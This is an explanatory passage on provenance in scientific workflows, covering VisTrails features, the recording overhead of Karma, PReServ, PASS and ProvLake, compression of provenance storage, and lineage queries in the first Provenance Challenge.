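The VisTrails team had concentrated on workflow design and did not add the execution layer, a log of runs, until the first Challenge, which included questions such as which executions of align_warp had taken place on a Monday. This simple log recorded machines, running times and any metadata from the run, but not intermediate data. When the organisers asked for certain averaged images from softmean, VisTrails could only show the part of the workflow that would produce them again, and the user could add a step to save them. The design in VisTrails' *SDM Provenance* likewise leaves users to specify which data products to store.

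### Caching, comparison and reuse

Scientists who explore data often run workflows that differ only in their last few steps. VisTrails saves time by storing the results of earlier steps in a cache and reusing them. Bavoil, Callahan and colleagues explain in *VisTrails* that the program computes a key for each step from its name, its parameters and all the steps and connections that lead to it. If the cache already has a result under that key, VisTrails uses it instead of executing the step. In the example, a scientist who runs version 4 and then version 8 waits for slicer only once.

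Caching made two medical imaging examples, whose workflows overlapped substantially, run 2 to 2.5 times as fast. In a third example, which drew pictures of the salt content of the Columbia River, the workflows had nothing in common, and managing the cache added less than one per cent to the running time. Caching is reliable only for steps that always give the same output for the same inputs and parameters. Developers could exempt steps that don't, such as those that use random numbers, and would also have to exempt a GenBank search.

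To compare two versions, a user drags one onto the other in the tree, and VisTrails finds the actions that lead from the first to the second. Going from version 4 to version 8 means undoing actions 4 and 3, which leads back to version 2, and then applying actions 5 to 8. VisTrails can undo actions because each has an inverse. Deleting a step, for example, reverses adding it. The display colours the steps that appear in only one version and greys out the shared ones, with a lighter grey for steps whose parameters differ. VisTrails had this feature before the Challenge, so the team could use it to answer the question about convert. But the feature compares workflow definitions, so two runs of the same version show no difference even if somebody edited an input file between them.

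Users can also compare the resulting pictures from different versions or settings side by side in a grid of cells, which the developers called a spreadsheet. They can link the cells so that rotating one picture rotates the others. In one example, VisTrails drew a scan of a patient's torso at four voxel sizes (a voxel is a three-dimensional pixel) between 1.25 and 3.5, so that the specialist could choose the most accurate picture.

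Scheidegger, Vo and colleagues (2007), in *Querying and Creating Visualizations by Analogy*, added two ways to reuse old workflows. In one, called query by example, the user draws part of a workflow in the usual editor and VisTrails highlights every version that contains it, so the user doesn't have to learn a query language.

VisTrails can also transfer a change from one workflow to another, using a feature called analogy. Suppose a scientist has added a smoothing step to one workflow and wants the same step in a second. The scientist selects the versions of the first workflow before and after the change, and then the second workflow. VisTrails matches corresponding steps in the two workflows, adapts the actions to the second workflow and applies them to make a new version.

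Finding the best correspondence is too slow in general, so VisTrails estimates it. For every pair of steps, one from each workflow, it calculates a score c from the input and output ports that the two steps share. It then repeatedly updates a similarity score π:

π<sub>k+1</sub> = αAπ<sub>k</sub> + (1 − α)c

The matrix A passes similarity between neighbouring pairs, so two steps score higher if the steps around them also match. The developers set α to 0.15, so the match depends mostly on the ports, and the neighbours mainly break ties. The estimate can be wrong. In one case, an analogy meant to insert a resampling step between a file and the rest of the workflow also left an old connection to the original file in place. The user can repair or discard such a result without losing anything, since the analogy creates a new version.

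Users adopted some of these features less readily than the developers had hoped. Freire, Koop and colleagues admit in *VisTrails*, a later chapter on the software's design, that most users were unfamiliar with analogies and even with the version tree, and needed time to get comfortable with them. The developers had also been better at adding features than documenting them.

### The 2008 study of students' version trees

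A record of every edit can also be used to study how people build workflows. In 2008 Lins, Koop and colleagues, in *Examining Statistics of Workflow Evolution Provenance*, analysed the version trees of thirty students on a scientific visualisation course at Utah. The students had used VisTrails for six tasks over four months. The instructor rated each task from 1 to 5 for expected difficulty and open-endedness:

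| Task | Subject | Difficulty | Open-endedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Two-dimensional techniques | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Scalar and vector fields | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | Surfaces and volumes from three-dimensional data | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | Diffusion tensor imaging and information visualisation | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | Open-ended visualisation | 5 | 5 |

Lins and colleagues counted the students' actions by date and divided them into changes to the workflow's structure, its parameters, and the layout of its boxes on the screen. The students did most of the work in the last few days before each deadline. In most tasks, the share of parameter changes varied the most between students, perhaps because some found good values sooner or spent less effort on fine-tuning. Task 5 involved more structural changes than Tasks 2, 3 and 4. The students had received example workflows for those three tasks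 but had to build their own for Task 5.

The study also found that trees with more branches tended to have more tags. Lins and colleagues took this as a sign that students returned to tagged versions because tags made those versions easier to find. That is plausible, but students who did more work would probably produce more of both, and the correlation does not show whether the branches began at tagged versions.

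The branches in the students' version trees indicate that they went back to earlier versions and continued from there, but their reasons are less clear. A student might branch after a failed attempt, or to build two workflows with the same beginning. Lins and colleagues compared two students' trees for the same task, one shorter and narrower than the other, and suggested that less branching indicated a more direct route to a solution. They had not yet compared the trees with the quality of the work, so they could not tell whether a more direct route led to better work. They also could not reliably measure how long an action took or tell where one work session ended and the next began.

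*Using VisTrails and Provenance for Teaching Scientific Visualization* (Silva, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) describes a course taught by Silva, one of VisTrails' designers, so its students were unusually well prepared to use the system. An instructor could use the version tree in class to show how a picture was made, including common mistakes, and give students the whole history afterwards. Students had to hand in the complete history of each assignment, which instructors could use to judge their own teaching and identify students who needed help.

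The study therefore shows that people who learn VisTrails in class, and have to use it, will branch and tag. It gives little evidence about whether working scientists would choose to do so. It also does not measure how often the students consulted their histories, because the version tree records only edits. Opening an old version to check a setting would have added nothing to the tree.

VisTrails' *History Tree Evaluation* outlines a more direct test, which would time people using the history feature. It reports an improvement in preliminary tests but gives no figures. The plan also favoured VisTrails, because a master's student would set the comparison times by doing the tasks with a basic tool such as Notepad, and the tasks had to be long enough to make VisTrails' advantage obvious.

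### Outside edits and old versions

The version tree recorded only edits made within VisTrails. If a step called an external script and the scientist changed that script in a text editor, the tree gained no new node. The execution log similarly missed some of the files that the brain-imaging programs used. When a step passed these programs the name of a header file, they might also open an image file with a matching name. They also created temporary files that did not appear in the workflow. VisTrails could not detect this activity without a recorder in the operating system.

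As in Taverna, a workflow that stored only a file's location gave no protection if someone later moved or edited the file. Freire and colleagues point out in their chapter that storing a hash can reveal that a file has changed but cannot help anyone find the original. The VisTrails developers later added a package that kept data in Git, a version-control system, and gave each file an identifier and a version number. This protected the files that users chose to manage with it.

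An old version of a workflow may not run even with the right data, because replaying its actions restores the workflow's definition but not the software it used. Koop, Scheidegger and colleagues note in *The Provenance of Workflow Upgrades* that library updates and differences between computers can make it impractical to start from the original steps. VisTrails could try to upgrade a workflow by replacing each outdated step with its current version and restoring the connections and parameters. A developer who had renamed a port also had to supply a rule for translating the old name.

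VisTrails saved the upgraded workflow as a new version in the tree, so the scientist could see exactly what had changed. But the new steps might compute something different, for instance because a developer had fixed a bug. The scientist could then have an exact record of the original workflow, which no longer ran, and an upgraded workflow that produced a different image.

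## What recording cost in time and storage

Recording runs and edits took computing time, disk space and people's work, together called capture overhead. This overhead may help explain why scientists rarely used lineage, since they would probably switch off a recorder that doubled the length of a run. Developers of several systems published timings and file sizes, but they described the human work without timing it.

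### Karma and PReServ

Karma collected provenance for a meteorology project called Linked Environments for Atmospheric Discovery (LEAD). In *Performance Evaluation of the Karma Provenance Framework for Scientific Workflows*, Simmhan, Plale and colleagues describe Karma as a service separate from the workflow engine. During a run, the engine and the programs it called sent short messages that marked the start or end of a workflow or program, or identified a data item that a program had read or written. A message broker forwarded these to Karma, which subscribed to them and stored them in a database. Karma assembled a provenance graph only when somebody asked for one.

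The broker allowed asynchronous recording, in which a program sends its message and continues without waiting for Karma to store it. In *Karma2*, Simmhan, Plale and Gannon (2008) measured an overhead of about 1% for a workflow with eight services and 271 data items.

PReServ, from the University of Southampton, was also a separate service. For each call to a program, it stored one statement that the call had taken place, one listing the data, and two linking the call to the data it had read and written. Groth, Miles and colleagues tried it on an analysis of how far protein sequences can be compressed, reported in *Recording and Using Provenance in a Protein Compressibility Experiment*. They found that recording took less than 10% of the execution time. The workflow compressed shuffled sequences with standard programs and measured the resulting sizes. *Provenance-Aware Bioinformatics Application*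 describes it step by step.

PReServ was sometimes faster than Karma when Simmhan and colleagues ran both systems on the same task in 2006, although the two results above might suggest that Karma's overhead was up to ten times lower. Their test program took in ten data items, produced ten more, and did nothing else except record provenance. For 175 calls in a row, PReServ needed 7.95 seconds and Karma 11.78. For 250 calls, PReServ needed 20.52 seconds and Karma about 18.5, because PReServ slowed down as its database filled. When 36 copies of a ten-step workflow ran at once, each copy took 18 seconds with Karma and 56 with PReServ.

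In these tests, however, PReServ stored only identifiers for data items, while Karma also stored each item's location, its size and the time a program had used or created it. As the number of items in a workflow rose to 2,000, Karma's recording time grew to 10.77 seconds, while PReServ's hardly changed. Karma's developers accepted the increase because 95% of LEAD workflows involved fewer than 250 items.

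None of these times can be expressed as a percentage slowdown, because the test programs did no scientific work. Simmhan and colleagues also imitated a storm-forecasting workflow, using programs that recorded the right provenance but computed nothing. The real workflow would have occupied 320 computers for a week. In a sample run of it, competition for the disks had made the running time vary so much that the researchers could not tell how much time recording added.

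### Recording in the operating system

PASS, short for Provenance-Aware Storage System, recorded provenance even for scientists who didn't use a workflow system. Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues (2006), in *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems*, modified the core of the Linux operating system to intercept system calls, the requests by which any program starts another program or reads and writes files. Suppose a user types `sort a > b`, which sorts the lines of file a and saves them in file b. PASS builds the record in four steps:

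1. When sort starts, PASS creates a record of the process, with its command line, its environment variables and the version of Linux.
2. When sort reads a, PASS adds a to the inputs of the process.
3. When sort writes b, PASS makes the process an ancestor of b.
4. PASS saves the result in a database that it keeps with the files.

PASS treated everything a process had read as a possible influence on its output, as Taverna did with a black-box step, so some files had odd ancestors. The developers were baffled to find that a simple sorted file was partly descended from mount, a program that attaches disks. This happened because a standard Linux library often reads a table of attached disks, which mount had updated.

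PASS also had to decide when a file had changed enough to count as a new version. Creating one for every write would have produced far too many records, so PASS normally waited until the program closed the file. But suppose one program reads file a and writes file b while another reads b and writes a. If neither file gets a new version in the meantime, each becomes its own ancestor. PASS checked for such loops and merged the programs involved into a single node. The code for this caused more errors than any other part of the system.

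Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues timed several workloads on a 500 MHz computer with PASS, and again with ordinary Linux and its ext2 file system:

| Workload | Without PASS | With PASS | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building Linux from its source code | 2,227 s | 2,461 s | 10.5% |
| Comparing the proteins of two bacteria | 309 s | 315 s | 1.65% |
| Writing one 100 MB file in sequence | 6.16 s | 7.11 s | 15.5% |
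| Reading that file in sequence | 0.90 s | 0.92 s | 2.0% |
| Creating 2,500 files of 4 KB | 0.91 s | 3.02 s | 232% |

The protein comparison, regular work for a computational biologist who used PASS early on, ran a program called BLAST and then a series of scripts. The developers called its overhead imperceptible. The 232% overhead for small files amounts to about two seconds, or less than a millisecond per file. A scientist creating a few thousand files would hardly notice, but a program that mostly created small files would take more than three times as long.

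### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The published figures for Karma, PReServ and PASS (about 1%, under 10%, and anything from 1.65% to 232%) do not show which recorder was the most efficient. If T is the running time, the overhead is:

(T<sub>with recording</sub> − T<sub>without recording</sub>) / T<sub>without recording</sub>

The overhead depends as much on the workload as on the recorder. If recording adds a tenth of a second to each step, the overhead is 0.1% for steps of 100 seconds, 1% for steps of 10 seconds and 100% for steps of a tenth of a second.

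Souza, Azevedo and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Runtime Capture of Multiworkflow Data Using Provenance*, tested this more systematically with their own system, ProvLake. They created 36 artificial workloads by varying the number of tasks, the length of each task and the number of data values to record per task. They ran each workload at least 50 times without recording, with ProvLake, and with an older system, Komadu, on the workloads it could handle. ProvLake's overhead was around 1% when tasks lasted 10 seconds on average, and about 0.1% when they lasted 100 seconds.

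Komadu's results varied much more with the workload, from almost no overhead to being unusable. On hundreds of 100-second tasks, it performed about as well as ProvLake. On hundreds of 0.1-second tasks with 200 data values each, the workload took 369 times as long with Komadu as with no recording, compared with about 1.1 times as long with ProvLake. Komadu failed altogether on thousands of parallel tasks. Souza and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, although they tuned Komadu according to its documentation.

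ProvLake saved time by placing messages in a local queue and sending them in batches to a server, preferably on a separate machine. The server did the heavier work of turning the messages into a provenance graph. The percentages therefore include the delay to the scientist's workflow but not the server's computing. Karma's tests also put the recorder, the broker and the database on separate machines, whereas PASS did all its work on the same computer that it slowed down.

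The systems also recorded different things, so a lower overhead may simply reflect a less detailed record. PASS recorded software libraries and environment variables, which Karma did not routinely collect, but PASS could not identify the scientific operation that a program performed. In *Layering in Provenance Systems*, Muniswamy-Reddy, Braun and colleagues argue that records from the operating system, the workflow and the application differ, and that all of them can be important.

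Short tasks became more important in work on large data because MapReduce, which splits a job into many pieces that run in parallel, multiplies the number of executions to record. *Provenance for MapReduce-based Data Intensive Workflows* (2011) extended Kepler to record provenance inside MapReduce jobs, and noted that nobody had yet studied in depth how recording affected the jobs' performance. According to *ProvLight*, the overhead can also be prohibitive on devices with little computing power, such as networked sensors.

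Faster computers have not removed the trade-off between detail and running time. Barnstorf (2025), in *Provenance Auditing in the GWDG*, reviewed the available tools for a computing centre in Göttingen and found none that met every requirement, despite some 30 years of attempts. More precise records still took longer to produce, and tools designed for many kinds of application could not supply details specific to one software library.

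### When provenance outgrew the data

Provenance took up little space in some tests. Building Linux under PASS produced 399 MB of files, and provenance added 44 MB, or about 11%. In other cases the provenance was much larger than the data. *Evaluation of a Hybrid Approach for Efficient Provenance Storage* (Xie, Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues, 2013) cites a PReServ store with more than 1 MB of provenance for 100 KB of data, and MiMI, an online database of protein information, with 6 GB of provenance for 270 MB of data, about 22 times as much.

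Such ratios are possible because the size of the provenance depends mainly on how many items and steps it covers, not on file size. In the PASS test with one 100 MB file, PASS added only ten records. A database of many short entries, each with its own history, can easily need more space for the histories than for the entries.

The storage format also affected how much space the records took up. For the same 16 simultaneous storm-forecasting workflows, Karma's database used 700 MB, while PReServ's used 8 GB even though it stored fewer details about each data item. With 20 workflows, PReServ filled its disk, so Simmhan and colleagues could not complete the test.

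Provenance records also accumulate. When Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues deleted the 2,500 small files from their test, the ordinary file system shrank to 24 KB, but PASS still took up 3,486 KB because it kept the provenance of deleted files in case other files descended from them. In a separate test, they added a comment to 8,310 of the Linux source files and rebuilt Linux. Provenance grew from 44 MB to 61 MB, because PASS has to record a small change in the same way as a large one. The developers considered it unsustainable to keep adding records without removing any.

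Xie and colleagues examined a PASS record of a build of the NetBSD operating system and found that lineage, meaning the links between items and their ancestors, took up less than 7% of the space. The rest identified the files and processes. About three quarters of this identifying information was duplicate text, such as environment variables repeated for one process after another.

### Storing repeated history once

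Records this repetitive can be compressed a lot. In 2008 Chapman and colleagues proposed two families of methods, factorisation and inheritance, and reported that they cut storage by a factor of up to about twenty. Factorisation stores repeated information once and refers to it wherever it occurs. Inheritance leaves out an item's history when that history can be taken from a larger item or from a rule for a whole category.

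In the brain-imaging workflow, for example, each of the three pictures depends on eleven step executions. Suppose a database stores four fields for each picture (name, width, height and format) and keeps a complete history for every picture and every field. The three pictures and twelve fields would each need 11 execution records, or 165 in total.

The fields have the same history as the picture they describe, so they can inherit it, which leaves 3 × 11 = 33 records. Nine of the eleven executions are also the same for all three pictures: four of align_warp, four of reslice and one of softmean. If the database stores these once and adds the separate slicer and convert executions for each picture, it needs only 9 + 6 = 15 records. Each picture then has a list of eleven short references to them:

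| Method | Execution records | References | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history for every picture and field | 165 | 0 | 33,000 bytes |
| Fields inherit from their picture | 33 | 0 | 6,600 bytes |
| Pictures also share execution records | 15 | 33 | 3,264 bytes |

The sizes assume 200 bytes per execution record and 8 bytes per reference. The total falls to about a tenth without losing any information. Storing the setting "-m 12" once, instead of in all four align_warp records, could save a little more.

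The saving depends on how wasteful the original format was. A provenance graph already stores each execution once, so in this example it would have started with 15 records instead of 165. When Xie and colleagues applied Chapman's methods to provenance graphs from Karma, the records shrank only to 39.5% of their original size. No two execution records were identical, and the only useful savings came from text repeated within them. Even a twentyfold reduction would have left MiMI with about 300 MB of provenance, more than its 270 MB of data.

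Xie and colleagues proposed a method based on techniques for compressing links between web pages. Neighbouring nodes in a provenance graph often share many ancestors, so one node's list of ancestors can be stored as differences from another's. It also replaces repeated text with short codes. The method compressed the Karma records further than Chapman's methods did, and in less time.

Compression may make queries slower or faster. In the brain-imaging example, a program looking up the history of a picture's width would first find that the width has no record of its own, then go to the picture, and then follow eleven references. But smaller records take less time to read from disk, and more of them fit in memory. Xie and colleagues tested the web-based method on PASS data and found that, just after the computer restarted, tracing all of an item's ancestors took about 19% longer than with uncompressed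 records. On the Karma data, some queries ran faster on compressed records than on uncompressed ones. Compression also makes updates more complicated, since changing one list of ancestors can mean rewriting others that depend on it.

### The work of adding recorders

The LEAD project automatically added Karma's recording calls to workflows and to the services that wrapped scientific programs. The people who supplied the programs had to insert the remaining calls by hand. These calls reported which data a program had read and written, so if someone left them out, Karma could have an accurate list of steps but lack the links between data items.

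ProvLake needed little extra code. In its developers' example, a few lines around one step record its inputs and output. But before adding such lines, programmers, scientists and a provenance specialist had to agree on the questions they would want to answer, find the relevant data in each workflow's code, and specify how the values were related. Separate teams then had to decide how to link their workflows, and revise the plan as their interests changed. ProvLake's overhead was low partly because it recorded only the values the teams had selected.

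PASS did not require changes to scientific programs, but its developers had to write about 5,100 lines of code for the operating system, and users had to run a modified version of Linux. Files from other computers arrived without a history. Recording what happened inside a program would still have required modifying that program.

Suppose a programmer spends eight hours adding recording calls to an analysis that takes an hour to run, and the recorder then adds 1%, or 36 seconds, to each run. The analysis would have to run 800 times before the added machine time matched the programmer's eight hours. If a scientist ran the workflow twenty times and then abandoned it, the recorder would add only 12 minutes in total.

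### Whether overhead explains disuse

For workflows with steps lasting seconds or minutes, machine overhead is a weak explanation for why lineage was rarely used. An extra 1% in running time is less than the variation that scientists already tolerated from busy disks and networks. Storage was a more serious problem, but often a manageable one. MiMI's 6 GB of provenance would have taken up 15% of the 40 GB disk in the PASS team's test computer, and that disk was not large even then. Overhead is a better explanation where programs created thousands of tiny files or ran thousands of very short tasks, or where the recorder could not keep up.

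Capture overhead is a reason not to record provenance, but it cannot explain why people ignored records they already had. Once Kepler's recorder was on by default, for example, it used time and storage whether or not users ever looked at the records.

Slow retrieval could have discouraged people from looking up lineage. Simmhan and colleagues found that PReServ took 209.5 seconds to return the records of 100 service calls because its database had no index and had to search every record. It ran out of memory when they tried to query 1,000 workflows. But this was a fault of PReServ's design. Karma, holding ten times as many workflows, returned 100 such records in 0.97 seconds. PASS took an average of 65 milliseconds to produce a script for recreating a file.

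## How lineage queries work, and the first Provenance Challenge

A database can easily retrieve a record by name. A lineage query is harder because nobody knows in advance how many records the answer contains or what they are called, so the program has to find each record by following an edge from the previous one. Most of the nine questions about the brain-imaging workflow in the first Provenance Challenge needed this kind of search. Several teams discovered that they had built systems to record provenance without thinking much about how people would query it.

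### Walking back from Atlas X Graphic

Query 1 asked for everything that caused Atlas X Graphic to be as it is. A program can answer this by keeping a list of files still to trace, starting with Atlas X Graphic. It takes a file off the list, finds the execution that produced it, and adds that execution's inputs to the list, skipping any it has already added. It repeats this until the list is empty. The trace ends at files such as the original scans, which no execution in the record produced.

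The Provenance Challenge page lists every procedure's inputs and outputs, so a reader can do the same walk by hand:

| Files to explain | Produced by | Executions | Inputs to explain next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas X Graphic | convert | 1 | Atlas X Slice |
| Atlas X Slice | slicer | 1 | atlas image and header |
| Atlas image and header | softmean | 1 | four resliced images and their headers |
| Four resliced images and their headers | reslice | 4 | four sets of warp parameters |
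| Four sets of warp parameters | align_warp | 4 | four anatomy images, the reference image and all their headers |

The answer contains 11 of the 15 executions and 26 of the 30 files, counting Atlas X Graphic itself.

Skipping files already seen avoids many repeat visits, even in a graph this small. The atlas image and its header both come from softmean, which read eight files, and all four align_warp executions read the same reference image. A program that followed every route separately would visit the reference image 16 times and make 100 file visits in total to find 26 different files.

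Query 2 was for the same history, excluding everything before softmean. The walk is the same but stops at softmean, so the answer contains only the softmean, slicer and convert executions. Query 3 was for stages 3, 4 and 5, which in this workflow are the same three executions.

These similar questions needed different methods in Karma, the recorder from the LEAD meteorology project. Simmhan, Plale and Gannon (2007), in *Query capabilities of the Karma provenance framework*, explain that Karma had a built-in function that traced lineage back a chosen number of levels. The team used it with no limit for query 1 and with a limit of three levels for query 3. The function could not stop at a named program, so for query 2 they wrote a loop that retrieved one level at a time.

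The team's published outline of this loop ends the whole search as soon as it reaches softmean. This works for Atlas X Graphic, whose history has no side branches after softmean. If convert had also read a caption file with a long history, the loop could have ended before tracing the caption's origins. A more general version would stop only on the branch that had reached softmean and continue on the others.

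### Why ordinary databases struggled

Most databases at the time were relational, meaning they stored data in tables that people queried in a language called SQL. A relational database can store a provenance graph as a table of edges, in which each row names a file and one of the files it came from. Finding the immediate sources of Atlas X Graphic then takes a single lookup. To go back two steps, the query has to join the table to itself, matching the source in one row with the result in another.

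Atlas X Graphic is five steps from the original scans, so the query needs five copies of the table. If the scientist replaces convert with two programs, the path becomes one step longer, and the same query stops at the warp parameters instead of reaching the scans. The person writing the query would have to know the length of the path beforehand, which is part of what a lineage query is supposed to find out.

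The solution is recursion, which means applying the same rule repeatedly to its own results. The 1999 version of the SQL standard included recursive queries. In a current database, a query for the ancestors of Atlas X Graphic might look like this:

```sql
WITH RECURSIVE lineage(item) AS (
  SELECT source FROM edges
  WHERE result = 'Atlas X Graphic'
  UNION
  SELECT edges.source FROM edges
  JOIN lineage ON edges.result = lineage.item
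)
SELECT item FROM lineage;
```

The part before UNION finds the immediate sources. The part after UNION finds the sources of whatever the query has found so far, and the database repeats this step until it finds no new sources. UNION also removes duplicates, so the result lists 25 different files.

In *Choosing a Data Model and Query Language for Provenance* (2008), Holland, Braun and colleagues considered lineage queries in recursive SQL complex and awkward. They belonged to the Harvard group that built PASS, which recorded provenance in the operating system. They argued that recursive SQL could repeat a simple step but could not easily describe a more complicated path or set conditions on the items along it. Two teams in the Challenge relied on relational queries. ZOOM, from the University of Pennsylvania, could not answer query 7, which compared two runs, and REDUX, from Microsoft Research,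 had to build a special tool for recursive queries.

Other teams stored provenance in XML, a text format that nests items inside other items. This suits a tree, where each item has only one parent, but the reference image belongs to the history of all four sets of warp parameters. A team could use cross-references instead of copying the image into four places, but the standard XML query languages could not follow them as paths. All the Challenge teams that used XML therefore wrote their own code to walk the graph. The Harvard group spent several months on a query system based on XQuery, an XML query language, then abandoned it because it was unpleasant to use.

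RDF, a format designed for linking data on the web, represents graphs directly. myGrid, the project behind Taverna, used it for its entry. But according to Holland and colleagues, RDF's query language, SPARQL, could not yet follow paths of arbitrary length. Teams got around this by spelling out each step or naming the end of the path in the query, which again required them to know part of the answer.

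### The nine queries

The organisers meant the Challenge to be informative rather than competitive. Each team published its version of the workflow, its provenance records and its query results on a shared website. Each team also filled in a row of a table to show which queries it could answer, which it considered relevant but could not yet answer, and which it considered irrelevant. Some teams ran the real image-processing programs, others used the dummy procedures, and some simulated the whole run.

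Accounts differ on the number of teams. An early draft of the organisers' editorial by Moreau and colleagues gives seventeen, but the published abstract gives sixteen. *Participating Teams (First Challenge)*, the website's list by Moreau (2006), has seventeen entries, including Cardiff University's Gridprovenance, which is missing from the sixteen in the later version of the editorial.

The nine queries fall into five groups according to what a system needed in order to answer them:

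| Requirement | Query | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | 1 | Everything that led to Atlas X Graphic |
| Ancestry | 2 | The same, without anything before softmean |
| Ancestry | 3 | The same, for stages 3, 4 and 5 only |
| Parameters and dates | 4 | Executions of align_warp with "-m 12" that ran on a Monday |
| Parameters and dates | 6 | Averaged images from softmean whose inputs had been through align_warp with "-m 12" |
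| Contents of data files | 5 | Atlas pictures from runs where an anatomy header contained "global maximum=4095" |
| Differences between runs | 7 | How a run with convert differed from one with pgmtoppm and pnmtojpeg |
| User annotations | 8 | Outputs of align_warp whose input images a user had labelled "center=UChicago" |
| User annotations | 9 | Atlas pictures that a user had labelled as speech, visual or audio, with their other labels |

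Holland and colleagues counted seven of the nine queries as involving paths through the graph. The other two are presumably queries 4 and 9, which the Harvard team answered only by filtering records.

The same team's answer to query 1 was more than five megabytes of text describing nearly 5,000 objects, compared with the 37 files and executions in the walk above (Holland, Seltzer and colleagues, 2007, *PASSing the provenance challenge*). PASS had recorded everything that happened on the computer, including the compilation of the image-processing programs. The answer was this long even after the team's query tool had removed 66,026 duplicate objects and 2,308 that added no information.

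This was a complete answer to the question as the organisers worded it, and some of the extra detail could be useful, since compiler options and shared libraries can affect a program's results. But the team admitted that the output was too large to be useful, even for such a small workflow. Query 2 was not much better, because stopping at softmean did not remove the history of the slicer and convert programs themselves.

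**Parameters and dates.** Query 4 needs the parameters recorded in a form that a program can search, but it doesn't need a walk through the lineage graph. Karma stored the parameter inside a message, so the team wrote an SQL query that joined several tables, searched the message text for the number 12, and checked the day of the week.

Even "on a Monday" can be ambiguous, because the day depends on the time zone. In Karma's example record, convert began at 23:56 UTC on Sunday 10 September 2006. If the run had started ten minutes later, the recorded day would have been Monday, although it was still Sunday evening in Indiana, where the team worked. An empty answer can also be misleading. The Chicago run described earlier took place on a Tuesday, so the correct answer for that run is an empty list. But its trace also lacked the "-m 12" setting, so a search of the trace alone would have found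 nothing even if the run had taken place on a Monday.

Query 6 combines a condition on a parameter with a condition on ancestry. The Harvard team answered it with three searches, each using the results of the one before. The first found the align_warp executions with the specified parameter value, the second found the softmean executions that descended from them, and the third found the images those softmean executions had written.

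Answering query 5 required opening the header files to look for the value 4095, as well as knowing which headers a run had read. The Harvard team used two searches to locate the headers and a third to trace forward from them to the atlas pictures. Queries about settings in a configuration file also require reading the file's contents.

Query 7 compares two slightly different runs of the workflow. The second run replaces three executions of convert with three of pgmtoppm and three of pnmtojpeg, so it has 18 executions instead of 15. VisTrails already had a version comparison feature for this, and Karma's team compared the graphs of the two runs. The Harvard team compared two text reports of about 110,000 lines each and got around 11,000 lines of differences. Most were only differences in the numbers that PASS had given to the same files, but they also included the text editor that someone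 had used to change the script.

Queries 8 and 9 depended on annotations that users had added. The Harvard team added the annotations for query 8 after the run, to show that a scientist could later mark a file as bad and find what came from it. Karma's developers did not attempt query 9, because they thought searching general annotations was a job for a separate catalogue.

The teams disagreed about whether some queries belonged in the Challenge. According to the Provenance Challenge workshop notes, one participant objected that these queries were more about annotations than provenance. Another replied that provenance was itself a kind of annotation, with time and causality added. A practical reason to include annotations was that someone who wants to know how a result came about may also need to know who started the run and what that person's role was.

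### Whether the answers agreed

Most teams could tackle all nine queries. myGrid marked every one as answered, Karma's team answered all but query 9, and the Harvard team responded to all of them. Moreau and colleagues called the Challenge highly successful, but wrote that it was unclear whether the teams had all obtained the same or equivalent answers. The table of results showed which queries each team said it had answered, but not whether the answers were correct.

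The organisers acknowledged that some of the questions were ambiguous, such as Query 6. Its main wording covers averages whose input images had been through align_warp with "-m 12", which suggests all four images. The explanation that follows requires only that softmean came after "an align_warp procedure" with that setting. If a scientist had used "-m 12" for three scans and a simpler model for the fourth, the average would fail the stricter test and pass the looser one. The standard workflow used "-m 12" for all four scans, so the results could not show which test a team had applied.

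Teams could also give different answers without misreading a question. Those that ran the workflow on different days should have answered query 4 differently, and the organisers let each team choose the level of detail for query 7. For query 1, a list of 11 executions and a report on 5,000 objects might both be correct. To compare them, someone would have to work out which objects in the longer answer corresponded to each item in the shorter one, and whether the rest were relevant.

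Inconsistent vocabulary made this harder, so the teams agreed to write glossaries linking their terms to each other's. They also planned a second Challenge in which one system would have to answer questions using another's records.

The results therefore show that a wide range of systems could produce some kind of answer about a small, successful run. They do not show how accurate the answers were. They also do not show how easily a scientist could have obtained them, because the people answering the queries had mostly built the systems themselves. The Harvard team had a suitable tool for query 1 but wrote a new one for the full set, and Karma's team answered four queries by writing SQL directly against the database instead of using its own query service.

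In October 2006, Simon Miles collected harder questions on the website under the title *New Provenance Queries*. In one, a user asks five years after the run how Atlas X Graphic was produced. By then, the software and file formats have changed and the scientist has left research to become a farmer. In another, the scans arrived by email, and the user wants to know who sent them. Other questions involved a second workflow that accidentally altered a set of warp parameters during the run, and a full disk that left the atlas image empty. Even with a better query language, a system could answer these only if someone had recorded the email, the interference or the disk failure.

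### Query languages made for provenance

In response to the Challenge, the Harvard group created PQL (Path Query Language), which it based on an earlier language called Lorel. A PQL query can describe a path through the graph, name it and compare it with other paths. For example, `INPUT+` means one or more input edges in a row, so a user can ask for all of a file's ancestors without writing a recursive query. Adding "-of" to an edge's name reverses its direction, which lets a user search for effects instead of causes.

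The group compared paths because the several computational scientists it had observed were often interested in "friends", its term for groups of files that had gone through the same processing. To find the friends of one resliced image, a query has to match the sequence of steps that produced it, even though the other images came from different scans.

By 2009 the group was using PQL on much finer-grained records. The Provenance Challenge's *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems (PASS)* page describes a version that tracked individual cells in a database. One query traced an astronomical measurement back to a row and column of the original data file. Another looked up the shared libraries used to compute the measurement, in case one of them had caused an error, and returned 26 files.

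PQL still could not find a dependency that PASS had not recorded. In the same workflow, one step checked that a file existed before another step loaded it. No data passed from the first step to the second, so the provenance graph had no path between them. The team could not tell from the graph whether the check had been necessary.

In *MTCProv*, Gadelha, Wilde and colleagues describe a query system of the same name that they built for Swift, the successor to the Chicago team's Virtual Data System. During the third Challenge, they had concluded that SQL queries over provenance often needed more complicated joins than most scientists had the time or willingness to learn. They kept a relational database but gave scientists a simpler language, SPQL, which MTCProv translated into SQL. In SPQL, the user names the kinds of information wanted, such as runs and files, and the translator generates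 the table joins. A built-in function, `ancestors`, contains the recursive query, so the user only has to supply a data item's identifier.

SPQL could also combine lineage with measurements and scientific parameters. In a study of protein structures, Gadelha and colleagues used a query to calculate that the executions leading to one result had taken about 690,000 seconds in total, or eight days if run one after another. Another query compared the length of each protein sequence with the time needed to model it.

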